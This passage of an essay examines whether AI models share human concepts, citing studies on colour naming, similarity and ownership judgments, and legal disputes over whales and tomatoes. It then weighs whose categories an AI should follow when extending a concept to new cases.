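*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes almost all convergence to similarities between the minds themselves. It describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both see the same grid and have the same small memory, but "top half" is a useful concept for the first player and "rim" for the second. A player with plenty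 of memory may need neither concept, because it can store what to do for each square.

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth answered that such differences should shrink as minds become more capable. A narrow system can function with a few of the natural abstractions, but one that can pursue many kinds of goals will need nearly all of them. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge. This makes it testable in principle, although a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying the system wasn't capable enough.

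The argument from culture is also weak because it assumes that AI systems differ from any person much more than people differ from each other. That may be true of an arbitrary machine, but today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their concepts could be closer to a typical American's than a Tsimane' farmer's are. If a language model groups things as people do, that only weakly supports the hypothesis, because the model may have learned the grouping from people and not from the world.

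### Comparing the distance to an AI with the distance between people

To find out whether an AI system diverges from people, researchers need to compare the distance between the system and a person with the distance between two people. If people split 70 to 30 on how to classify something, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

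| Who answers | Agrees with a random person | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| A system that always gives the majority answer | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| A system that gives the majority answer 70% of the time | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| A coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If average agreement with people is the measure of how humanlike a system is, a system that always gives the majority answer scores higher than a random person or a system that reproduces human disagreement. When a share *p* of people give the majority answer, the majority system's advantage over a random person is (2*p* − 1) × (1 − *p*), which peaks at 12.5 percentage points when *p* is 75%.

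An AI system can have high average agreement with people and still miss a minority's conceptual scheme. Suppose the same 30% of people differ from everyone else on a hundred questions, perhaps because they group fish by habitat and the others group them by ancestry. A system that always gives the majority's answer never agrees with this minority, but its average agreement is still 70%. The average would be the same if a different 30% dissented on each question, although there would then be no minority scheme to miss.

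The system in this example is within the human range, since anyone in the majority would give the same answers. The problem is that a great many people may consult the same system, or several systems that all give the majority's answers. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that researchers typically evaluate models against average human performance, and warns that claims of alignment can overstate the match if they ignore individual differences.

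Comparing a system's distance from people with the distance between people can also make the test too easy. When people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two of them agree half the time, and random answers would agree with a person just as often. A system can therefore match the distance between people on such questions without having anything like a human concept.

### Color naming by vision-language models

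*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara et al., 2025) tested six small models that take both images and text. The researchers showed the models the 330 color chips from Berlin and Kay's experiment and asked them to name each chip in one word. The models gave the human name 83–100% of the time on 111 highly saturated chips, where people agree most, and 64–83% of the time on the full set.

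We cannot tell whether the AI models fall outside the human range on less typical colors without knowing how often two people give the same name to these chips. The standard for the full set came from two mathematical models of color naming, and people also agree less about duller and in-between colors.

In the main experiment, the models answered freely about 957 colors, 100 times per color, in English and nine other languages. In English, 21 terms occurred in every model's answers and made up 67.7% of all answers. Chinese had 22 shared terms and Spanish had 13, but French, Italian and Portuguese had only 6 or 7.

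Gomez-Villa and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training data in most languages. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, one model weak in a language is enough to lower the count for all of them. The count also measures only how much the models' vocabularies overlap, so it can't show whether they name colors as speakers do, such as whether a model answering in Italian divides *blu* from *azzurro* where Italians do.

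### Judging which objects are alike

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked models which of three objects was the odd one out and collected 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects. They could describe the models' judgments with 66 dimensions, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now long out of date.

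*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models on 128 of these objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions such as "Is a lion more similar to a banjo or a car?" The researchers used each model's answers to build a map on which similar objects lie close together, then measured how well it matched a map based on human judgments. The maps from models trained to follow instructions matched the human map better than those from models without this training, while model size made little difference.

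The human map pools the judgments of 12,340 people, so it may not match any one person's, just as the average speaker in models of color naming may not match any real speaker. These studies show that the models share much of the overall structure of human judgments, but not whether a model is closer to the average than a typical person is, or whose judgments it fails to match.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) avoids pooling by comparing a model's choices with more than 450,000 choices by individual people. But such a score is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people make the same choice. In the example above, a system that agreed with a random person 65% of the time would score below the majority answer's 70% but would still agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

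The same uncertainty affects *Aligned Machine* (2026), which reports how often word and image embeddings agree with people's comparisons of similarity. Text models agreed with people 57–69% of the time, and models that also handle images agreed 52–57% of the time. A score of 69% would be almost the best possible if the questions typically split people 70 to 30, but poor if people were nearly unanimous.

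Lists of examples are even harder to interpret. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the members that people and models listed for Italian categories and found no significant overlap. But some of the models' examples were valid and people just hadn't recalled them. A model and a person may list different kinds of pasta and still agree that everything on both lists is pasta.

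### Whether models have a different standard of simplicity

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether models strike the same balance as people between simple categories and informative ones. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychological studies of the 1970s. They then clustered the items using embeddings from more than 40 models.

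The models' clusters matched the human categories fairly well, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But most models' embeddings poorly predicted which items people consider typical, with correlations below 0.2. People also disagree about typicality, as tree experts and students do about the Amur maple, so these low correlations don't place the models outside the human range.

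Shani and colleagues also scored the categories by adding their complexity, measured in bits as in the information bottleneck, to a measure of how spread out the items in each category are. The models' clusters had lower, and therefore better, scores than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

If this is right, people and models differ in a basic way over which categories are worth having, but the score, like description length, depends on the system used to measure it. Its second part depends on distances between embeddings, and the clustering method works by making those distances small. Human categories were not designed for a model's embedding space, so they are likely to look wasteful there even if they are very efficient by a human sense of similarity.

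### Ratings of words and sentences

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much people's word ratings differ from one another, as well as from those of language models. It uses two surveys in which people rated a total of about 4,442 words on emotion, mental imagery, the senses (how much one experiences a flower by smelling it) and movement (how much one experiences it through actions of the torso). The researchers gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. For each feature and model, they tested whether the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's were.

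The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model was further away.

| Features | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and similar | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

These results place the models outside the typical human range for most features related to the body. Every success with the senses and movement came from GPT-4, so the gap may well have narrowed further in the much stronger models released since. The study may also overstate how closely the models match people, because its sample prompt asked how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model can predict what people will say about a word without using the concept in the same way.

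How closely AI systems appear to match people also depends on what is compared. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), the models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly well with people's. But the models' patterns of similarity between sentences resembled people's patterns less than people's resembled each other.

### Who owns a sword made from someone else's iron

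The most informative comparison concerns ownership. For *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 stories in which two to four people have a claim to the same thing. In one, somebody forges a sword from another person's iron. The researchers asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. Who counts as the "owner" is disputed in these stories, so the task is close to the problem of extending a concept.

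The similarity score is based on how many points one would have to move to make two answers identical. It averaged 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. By this measure, a model's answer is, on average, about as close to a person's as another person's is.

The models did not reproduce the range of human opinion. Across the main dimensions on which people differed, the models' answers varied only about a third as much. People split into distinct groups in 14 stories, but the models did so in only 5. For the sword, one group of people gave its maker about 14 points and a larger group gave about 70. The models also gave about 70, which matched the larger group's view but left out the smaller group's.

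In another story, about a shared tent, one group of people gave the original purchaser about 51 points and another gave all 100. The models gave about 70, which matches neither group. The average distance between a model's answer and a person's doesn't show this mismatch, because it can equal the average distance between two people. If the two groups were equally large, two random people would agree half the time and be 49 points apart the other half, an average difference of 24.5 points. An answer of 70 is 19 points from one group and 30 from the other, which also averages 24.5.

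Sometimes the models disagreed where people did not. In one story, a person uncovers a piece of amber but loses it to a wave before picking it up, and someone else later finds and takes it. People typically gave all the points to the later finder, while the models split into two groups, one giving this person about 40 points and the other about 70.

The models also responded differently from people to changes in the situation. People gave the maker of an object 43 fewer points when the material was gold than when it was grass, while the models gave 21 fewer. When others in the story recognized a later holder as the owner, the models gave that holder 16 more points than when they did not, while people gave about 4 fewer. The stories differed in other ways too, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. They do suggest that a model may agree with people about one case and disagree about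 the next.

All the participants were recruited in China, so the study can't show whether the models' answers about amber would be unusual elsewhere. It does show that the models' answers fall outside this group's range on some questions and cover only part of it on others.

### Whose categories multilingual models reproduce

If models learn concepts from text, they might use different ones in different languages. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a 2025 study by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang. They asked the same questions in English and Chinese of two models, OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. Both models put more weight on groups and context when answering in Chinese, as Chinese participants tend to do in psychological studies. In English, they leaned toward individual goals and analytic reasoning, as Americans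 tend to do.

*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested eight models on 30 to 60 items in each main experiment and found that the language of the question had almost no consistent effect. A few models shifted on particular tasks, but none shifted on all of them. Sun and Wang wrote new items because the original ones weren't available, and they asked the models to justify their answers, so this wasn't an exact replication. Still, an effect that largely disappears with new items and more models is a poor basis for saying that a model thinks like a Chinese person when it answers in Chinese.

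*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of how GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 categorize words. The researchers gave each model sets of three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", and asked which two were most closely related. Earlier studies had found that East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of a relationship between them, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. The researchers ran the test 100 times for each model in each language.

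The models reversed the human pattern, with the American model scoring 8.10 for pairing by relationship and the Chinese model 6.04. Averaged over both models, scores were almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04). Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that language does not trigger a different way of thinking.

But the two models shifted in opposite directions between languages, which the average doesn't show. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The overall averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English. Only GPT-4o's shift was in the direction that studies of bilingual people would suggest.

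The study shows that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of whose categories it will reproduce. It doesn't show that either model is outside the human range, because the researchers compared the models with the direction of a known difference between groups, not with people's answers to the same items. A hundred runs of one model are also weak evidence about other models from the same country.

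There is some evidence that models favor one culture when the user doesn't name one. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors a model produced with and without a named culture. When no culture was named, the metaphors were often closest to those it produced for the United States. For some combinations of culture and concept, the model also kept repeating nearly the same metaphor. The audit was preliminary, and it compared the model's answers with the model's own metaphors for each culture, not with metaphors from people who live there. But it suggests that users who don't name a culture may get an American scheme without knowing it.

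## Which people's concepts an extension should follow

We can know whose categories an AI system reproduces without knowing whose it should reproduce. People had to choose between competing categories long before AI systems existed. Courts have done so repeatedly, because whether someone owes a tax or a fine can depend on what a word covers.

An extension could follow the concept held by the person who used the word, by the majority of a community, by experts, or by people as they would be if they knew more and had thought harder. We could also choose an extension to suit the purpose at hand, or keep several open for as long as possible. Old disputes about whales, tomatoes and jade are a good test of these answers, because we know who disagreed and how the disputes turned out.

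### Whale oil, tomatoes and jade

In 1818, New York law required dealers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded, to protect the public from contaminated oil. The penalty was $25 a barrel. The Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* that Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. James Maurice, a fish oil inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil.

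Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to decide for Maurice, the inspector.

Judd asked for a new trial. The judge waited for the outcome of a new bill on fish oil, which in the end limited inspection to oil from fish livers. He concluded from this change that the old law must have covered whale oil, and he denied Judd's request. This inference is weak, since legislators may also reword a law because they think a court has misread it.

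The jurors followed common usage rather than zoology. They only had to decide what "fish oil" meant in a law about barrels, so they could do this without rejecting anything Mitchill said about whales.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about tomatoes in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). Four importers named Nix had brought tomatoes to New York from the West Indies in the spring of 1886. The tariff put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit, and Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged the 10%. The importers paid under protest and sued to get their money back.

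The importers' lawyer read out dictionary entries that define a fruit as the part of a plant that contains the seeds. Two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years testified that the words "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in the trade. Justice Horace Gray reasoned that the words must therefore have their ordinary meaning, and the importers lost. He granted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas, but wrote that buyers and sellers commonly call all of these vegetables, which people grow in kitchen gardens and eat with the soup, fish or meat rather than for dessert.

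In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the Chinese applied one word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without recognizing a difference. Joseph LaPorte gives a different account in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. According to the philosopher Neil Levy's 2004 review of the book, LaPorte holds that Chinese carvers had worked with nephrite alone for thousands of years, and that when jadeite reached them they saw at once that it was a different stone. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to jadeite anyway.

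The people who wanted to include jadeite evidently prevailed because its properties were very similar to those of the stone they knew. However, the Chinese word *yù* is broader than the English word "jade". In a 2025 history of jade's names, Lotus Gemology explains that *yù* covers many carving stones, including agate, lapis lazuli and turquoise, which share beauty, toughness and the ability to take a polish. Jadeite also has its own Chinese name, *fěi cuì*. If *yù* was already this broad when jadeite arrived, including another tough and beautiful stone did not change the word's meaning much.

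The English word "jade" comes from *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", the name Spaniards in the Americas gave to a green stone, a type of jadeite, that they believed could cure kidney disease. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, Europeans later forgot the original stone and applied its name to carvings arriving from China. Damour, who discovered that the word covered two minerals, analyzed a white piece of nephrite in 1846. In 1863 he gave the name jadeite to a green stone that French soldiers had looted from the Summer Palace outside Beijing. Mineralogists then had a precise name for each mineral, but other people kept calling both jade.

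### Whether a scheme fixes its own extension

In both court cases, the parties argued as if the word already had an extension and the court only had to find it. The philosopher Mark Wilson questioned this assumption in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) with a story about islanders who have never seen an airplane. If they first see one fly in and land, they call it a bird, and they go on calling airplanes birds. If the plane instead crashes unseen in the jungle and they find it months later with the crew camped around the wreck, they call it a house, and it never occurs to them that it might be a bird. Either way, they believe they are using the word as they always have.

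The islanders have the same conceptual scheme in both versions of the story until they encounter the plane. If that scheme had already determined whether airplanes are birds, they would be wrong in one version, but we can't tell which from their earlier use of "bird."

Putnam's theory suggests that calling the plane a bird would be a mistake. On his view, a word like "bird" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the birds people have already pointed to, and an airplane does not have it. But the islanders could learn how airplanes work, accept all of it, and still say that there are two sorts of bird, one that lays eggs and one that carries passengers. The Itza' did something like this when they classed the Spaniards' horses as a kind of tapir.

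LaPorte's view lies in between. He argues that the word "fish" had been vague and that scientists made it more precise in a way that excluded whales, rather than discovering that whales had never been fish. They could have included whales instead, but according to Levy, they could not rightly have decided that whales were rodents. This seems the most plausible reading of Wilson's story too. A conceptual scheme rules out most extensions but allows several, so people still have to choose among them.

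### The speaker and the majority

When someone makes a request, there is a good case for following her concepts. If she asks a household robot to bring fruit for dessert and it brings tomatoes, it has failed her, even though botanists classify tomatoes as fruit.

A law is different because it applies to many people at once. If each defendant's own concept counted, Judd would have owed nothing as long as he sincerely thought whale oil wasn't fish oil, while a neighbor with the same barrels and a different idea of fish would have owed $75.

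Speakers can also be wrong by their own standards. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and now fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts that he was mistaken, rather than replying that he was using the word in his own way. Burge then imagines the same man in a community where everyone, including doctors, also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There his fear could be correct, even though his body and private history are the same. Burge concludes that what a person's concept covers depends partly on other people.

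Someone who wants to follow the individual speaker can accept all this by counting the speaker's readiness to be corrected as part of her concept. That is reasonable, but it often means following the people whose corrections she would accept.

The majority's concepts are the obvious ones to follow, because people have to be able to tell in advance what a rule covers, and their best guide is how most people around them talk. Gray made essentially this argument in *Nix v. Hedden*, but nobody in the case surveyed how people talked. The Court held that judges know the ordinary meanings of words in their own language, and that dictionaries only help their memory. Gray was very likely right about tomatoes in 1893, but relying on judges' own sense of a word is risky as a general method, because disagreement between speakers is often hidden and people tend to overestimate how many others share their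 unusual judgments.

There may also be no majority for any one extension. Hong's Yi speakers split three ways over their broadest word for animals. Some applied it only to mammals, some to mammals and birds, and the largest group to mammals, birds and bugs. If they voted on one kind of animal at a time, 75% would include birds but only 42% would include bugs. The word would then cover mammals and birds, an extension that only a third of the speakers use. So the result of following the majority can depend on whether people vote on whole extensions or on single cases.

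Defenders of majority rule can reply that any clear procedure announced beforehand is better than leaving people to guess. This argument is fair for laws but less convincing for a medical word, because most people have no opinion about what it covers and would rather ask a doctor.

### Deferring to experts

*Semantic deference* is a speaker's readiness to let others, usually experts, settle what a word applies to. Putnam described it in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Similarly, someone who buys a gold ring wants it to be gold by a chemist's test, even if neither she nor the jeweler knows how to perform it.

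Philosophers often attribute the theory of names for natural kinds jointly to Putnam and Saul Kripke. Ian Hacking objects in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that the two ended up with very different theories. They did agree that these names get their meaning from the things they refer to, not from a description.

Experts know which properties go together, so their categories usually support better predictions. If a doctor and a patient disagree about what counts as arthritis, following the doctor's concept is more likely to lead to the right treatment.

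People defer to experts about only some words. The public eventually accepted that whales are not fish, though a jury in 1818 did not. People still call both jadeite and nephrite "jade." Levy reports that people first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone and later extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure, but they kept "ruby" for red stones and excluded stones that differ from rubies only in color. Even chemists, who know what is in river water, mostly use the word "water" as everyone else does.

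The history of "jade" is especially hard to square with the idea that hidden structure determines what a word applies to. If the word applies to whatever has the structure of the first stones Europeans called jade, it applies to the American stones, and the nephrite in China's famous carvings is not jade. One could answer that later speakers attached the word to new samples. But then their usage determines which samples count, and mineralogists analyze those samples only afterward.

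A defender of deference can retreat to the more modest claim that we should follow experts about a word when its users would want to. This works well for "gold" and "arthritis", but it doesn't settle which experts to follow when they disagree, as botanists and furniture makers would about "hardwood". Experts may also press for a change that nobody else needs. According to the review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, there is no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs or that snakes are lizards, since people seldom tell animals apart in order to keep up with theories of their ancestry.

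Levy instead questions how much LaPorte's history proves. If Chinese speakers distinguish nephrite from jadeite, they may call both stones jade only in the way English speakers sometimes call koalas bears. English speakers who do this will usually concede, if pressed, that a koala is not really a bear. Chinese jewelers seem unlikely to concede the same about jadeite, given how much they value it, but finding out would require asking them.

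### What people would accept after learning and reflection

Asking people what they would concede if pressed suggests that an extension could instead follow the concepts they would have if they were better informed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and that it should act only where these improved wishes agree. This proposal about wishes is easy to apply to words as well. An AI would extend "fish" as people would after they had learned some anatomy and considered what they needed the word for.

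This approach is attractive because it corrects mistakes without handing authority to anyone else. Burge's patient is a small example, since he accepts the doctor's correction by his own standards. Armstrong gives a larger one in Daniel Filan's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He thinks the sentence "all men are created equal" leads relatively directly to votes for women. The men who wrote the sentence did not intend that, and anyone who followed their usage, or the majority's, would have stopped far short of it.

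Wilson's islanders are a problem for this answer. They could settle on different words for airplanes depending on the order in which they learned the same facts, and they would endorse either word on reflection. Armstrong mentions a similar choice for values. One could extend people's particular preferences first and then fit them to their general principles, or one could start with the principles. He does not know which would work better.

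Yudkowsky would reply that the AI should do nothing where people's reflections fail to agree. That is prudent for a machine that might remake the world, but it doesn't help a judge, who has to decide whether the importers get their money back. It is also impossible to observe what people would think under ideal conditions, so whoever estimates it could easily read their own opinions into the answer.

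Researchers could test a more limited version by explaining the facts to a group of ordinary people, letting them discuss a new case for a few days, and seeing what they conclude. If several groups heard the facts in different orders and still reached the same conclusion, that would be good evidence that the order didn't affect it.

### The purpose at hand

Whether to count a whale as a fish can reasonably depend on what the classification is for. New York's inspection law was meant to protect buyers from contaminated oil. If whale oil can be contaminated as easily as cod oil, there is good reason to inspect both, even if anatomists don't class whales as fish. Someone writing a textbook on breathing, however, should group whales with cows. The tree experts who sorted trees by use and then reasoned about them by botanical relationship switch categories in this way without trouble.

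Purpose also matters more in Gray's opinion than it seems to. He asked whether tomatoes, "considered as provisions", are vegetables or fruit, and answered by describing when people eat them.

A law's purpose can be as hard to determine as the meaning of its words. Months after the verdict in *Maurice v. Judd*, New York had a new law that covered only oil from fish livers, so perhaps the legislators had never cared much about whale oil. It is hard to see what purpose would help in *Nix v. Hedden*, since a tariff meant to raise money gives no reason to tax tomatoes but not peaches. The people involved also have their own purposes, as Maurice did when he resigned because the new law made his post worth too little to keep.

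Still, arguing about purposes seems better than arguing about words. The legislature settled what it wanted inspected by passing a clearer law, and more testimony about whales would not have settled that.

### Keeping several extensions open

Sometimes nobody needs to choose between concepts. Armstrong points out that the old concept of temperature split into two, a quantity in physics and the way warm or cold air feels to us, and people use both without trouble. Jewelers could likewise keep using the word "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite after mineralogists distinguished them.

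Armstrong's proposal for AI builds on this. He divides concept extrapolation into two steps, generating the possible extensions and then choosing among them, and his own work has focused on the first. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained AI players tended to ignore it and run to the right. Armstrong wants a system to generate both "reach the coin" and "go right" as possible goals, and then ask which one its designers intended.

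Even the first step, generating possible extensions, depends on someone's sense of what matters. Armstrong describes a task in which every image shows the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features that could decide the label, the top digit and the bottom one, but a computer can find hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. The features worth separating depend on which images the system is given next. It should separate top from bottom if the new images show a zero above a one, but left from right if they show digits whose left and right halves don't match. So a system that has been given only one community's unusual cases may never generate the extensions that another community would consider.

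For the second step, a system can ask people or look for a compromise. Suppose it has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether its goal is to make people happy or to make such videos. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores for the two goals, which favors the same plans as multiplying the scores. If each of 100 units of effort adds one point to either score, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, a split of 90 to 10 gives 900, and spending everything on one goal gives zero. The system would therefore make many people happy as well as making many videos.

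Filan objects that no such mixture exists when two readings are exact opposites. For example, a person might want a high bank balance always, or a high one until a certain date and a low one after that. Armstrong answers that a system should ignore strange reversals unless something in the person's behavior points to them, just as people ignore "grue". He also calls the mixture a placeholder. His answer relies on people being clear about which changes matter. They are clear that arbitrary dates don't, but they disagreed about whales, where one party thought that breathing air was decisive and the other thought it had nothing to do with oil.

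Many decisions are yes or no, but people can postpone them without much trouble more often than one might think. The Nix importers paid their duty "under protest", which let the tomatoes into the country while both readings of "vegetable" remained possible for seven years. An AI system could similarly take steps it can reverse and record that it was unsure.

### Pluralistic alignment and its reference groups

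AI researchers have begun to design systems that represent disagreement between people instead of averaging their views, an aim they call *pluralistic alignment*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three forms. A system with *Overton pluralism*, asked whether a tomato is a vegetable, would present the range of answers that people support. One with *steerable pluralism* would answer as a botanist or a cook would, if the user asked it to. One with *distributional pluralism* would say "vegetable" about as often as people in a given population do.

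In each case, someone has to specify whose answers count. Wu and Bodhwani sort these reference groups into whole populations, countries or regions, and social or demographic subgroups. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a reference group clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 appear more than once in this table.

| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
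|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Testing a model on a broad group can hide large errors about the smaller groups within it. Suppose that 80% of sailors and 20% of farmers call a whale a fish, and that there are as many sailors as farmers. A model that predicts 20% for sailors and 80% for farmers will still predict, correctly, that half of the two groups combined call it a fish. Testing smaller groups separately reveals such errors, but each has fewer people to survey, so a researcher may mistake chance variation for a real difference.

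Giving every viewpoint equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one viewpoint into two can double its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If a system counted taxonomists and field botanists as separate viewpoints and all cooks as one, it would classify tomatoes as fruit by two votes to one.

None of the reference groups in the table consists of experts as such. Wu and Bodhwani discuss research on professional roles in health care, but they treat a role as different in kind from a demographic group. The lack of an expert group is a significant gap for anyone extending concepts, because training can change how people classify as much as nationality does, and because people often want to defer to experts. For example, a system that matched the national distribution of opinion about what counts as arthritis would represent the public's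 views but be of little use to a patient.

Pluralistic alignment is best understood as a way to keep several extensions and label each with the people whose concepts it follows. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that combining people's preferences can be useful when a system must choose an action, but their three forms of pluralism don't determine how it should choose.

### An anthropological criticism

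These methods still assume that we can learn what people value by collecting and counting their answers. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) argues that AI alignment frameworks make this assumption and others. According to the paper, they treat values as things to infer from behavior and express in numbers, assume that those numbers capture what matters, and assume that a sufficiently precise value is suitable for a machine to maximize.

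Behavior alone may not show what a person means. On camera, a quick contraction of the eyelid could be a twitch, a wink or somebody making fun of a wink. Anthropologists use the term *thick description* for an account that includes the intentions and social conventions needed to tell these apart. Similarly, two people who both tick "yes, a whale is a fish" may be doing different things, such as reporting a belief about anatomy or siding with their church.

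A survey treats each person as a separate source of opinions, but Schmer-Galunder points out that many societies think of persons as made up of their relations to others, to a community or to a particular place. For people who think this way, adding up individual answers misdescribes how their group makes decisions. Schmer-Galunder adds that technical skill doesn't make AI researchers competent to interpret other people's lives, and wants affected communities to have more authority over that interpretation.

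Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that anthropologists have no grounds to feel superior about this. They developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial governments, and imposed categories on people who had no say in them.

The criticism applies most strongly to distributional pluralism, which matches frequencies, and less strongly to a system that presents several viewpoints in the words of those who hold them. Giving authority to affected communities also leaves open what to do when a community is divided. The people affected by New York's oil law included dealers, inspectors and everyone who bought oil, and they wanted different things. Schmer-Galunder offers a change of orientation but no procedure, so the criticism is more useful for recognizing that a reference group is a choice than for deciding which one to choose.

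### Disputes about classification and disputes about values

People who argue over a word may disagree about the facts, about how to classify things given the facts, or about what ought to happen. A simple way to find out which is to forbid the word and see what they still disagree about. Without the words "fruit" and "vegetable", the Nix importers and the customs collector would have agreed about where a tomato's seeds are and when people eat tomatoes, but they would still have disagreed about who should keep the import duty.

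In that case, the Court's decision that tomatoes were vegetables settled whether they were taxed, because Congress had imposed the duty on "vegetables." Nobody needed to ask whether taxing them was fair. This is a large part of why legal categories are useful, and also why people with money at stake care how plants are classified.

Facts can sometimes settle both whether a word applies and what to do. Suppose two doctors agree that surgeons may take organs only from the dead, and that death means the permanent loss of all brain function. If they disagree about whether a patient is dead, it is because one of them thinks the brain might recover. Better tests will end their disagreement about whether to call the patient dead and whether surgeons may take the organs, so here it makes sense to follow whoever knows most about brains.

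In other disputes, the classification depends on values. Armstrong observes that people have extended human rights fairly easily because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that some of the fiercest fights are over fetuses and embryos, where it isn't. Two people can agree about every stage of an embryo's development and still disagree about whether it is a human being in the sense that matters for rights, because they disagree about how we should treat it. An embryologist can correct either of them about the facts but has no special authority over where to draw the boundary. If Neanderthals, another of Armstrong's examples, were still alive in large numbers, a geneticist could tell us exactly how closely they were related to us, but we would still have to decide whether to let them vote.
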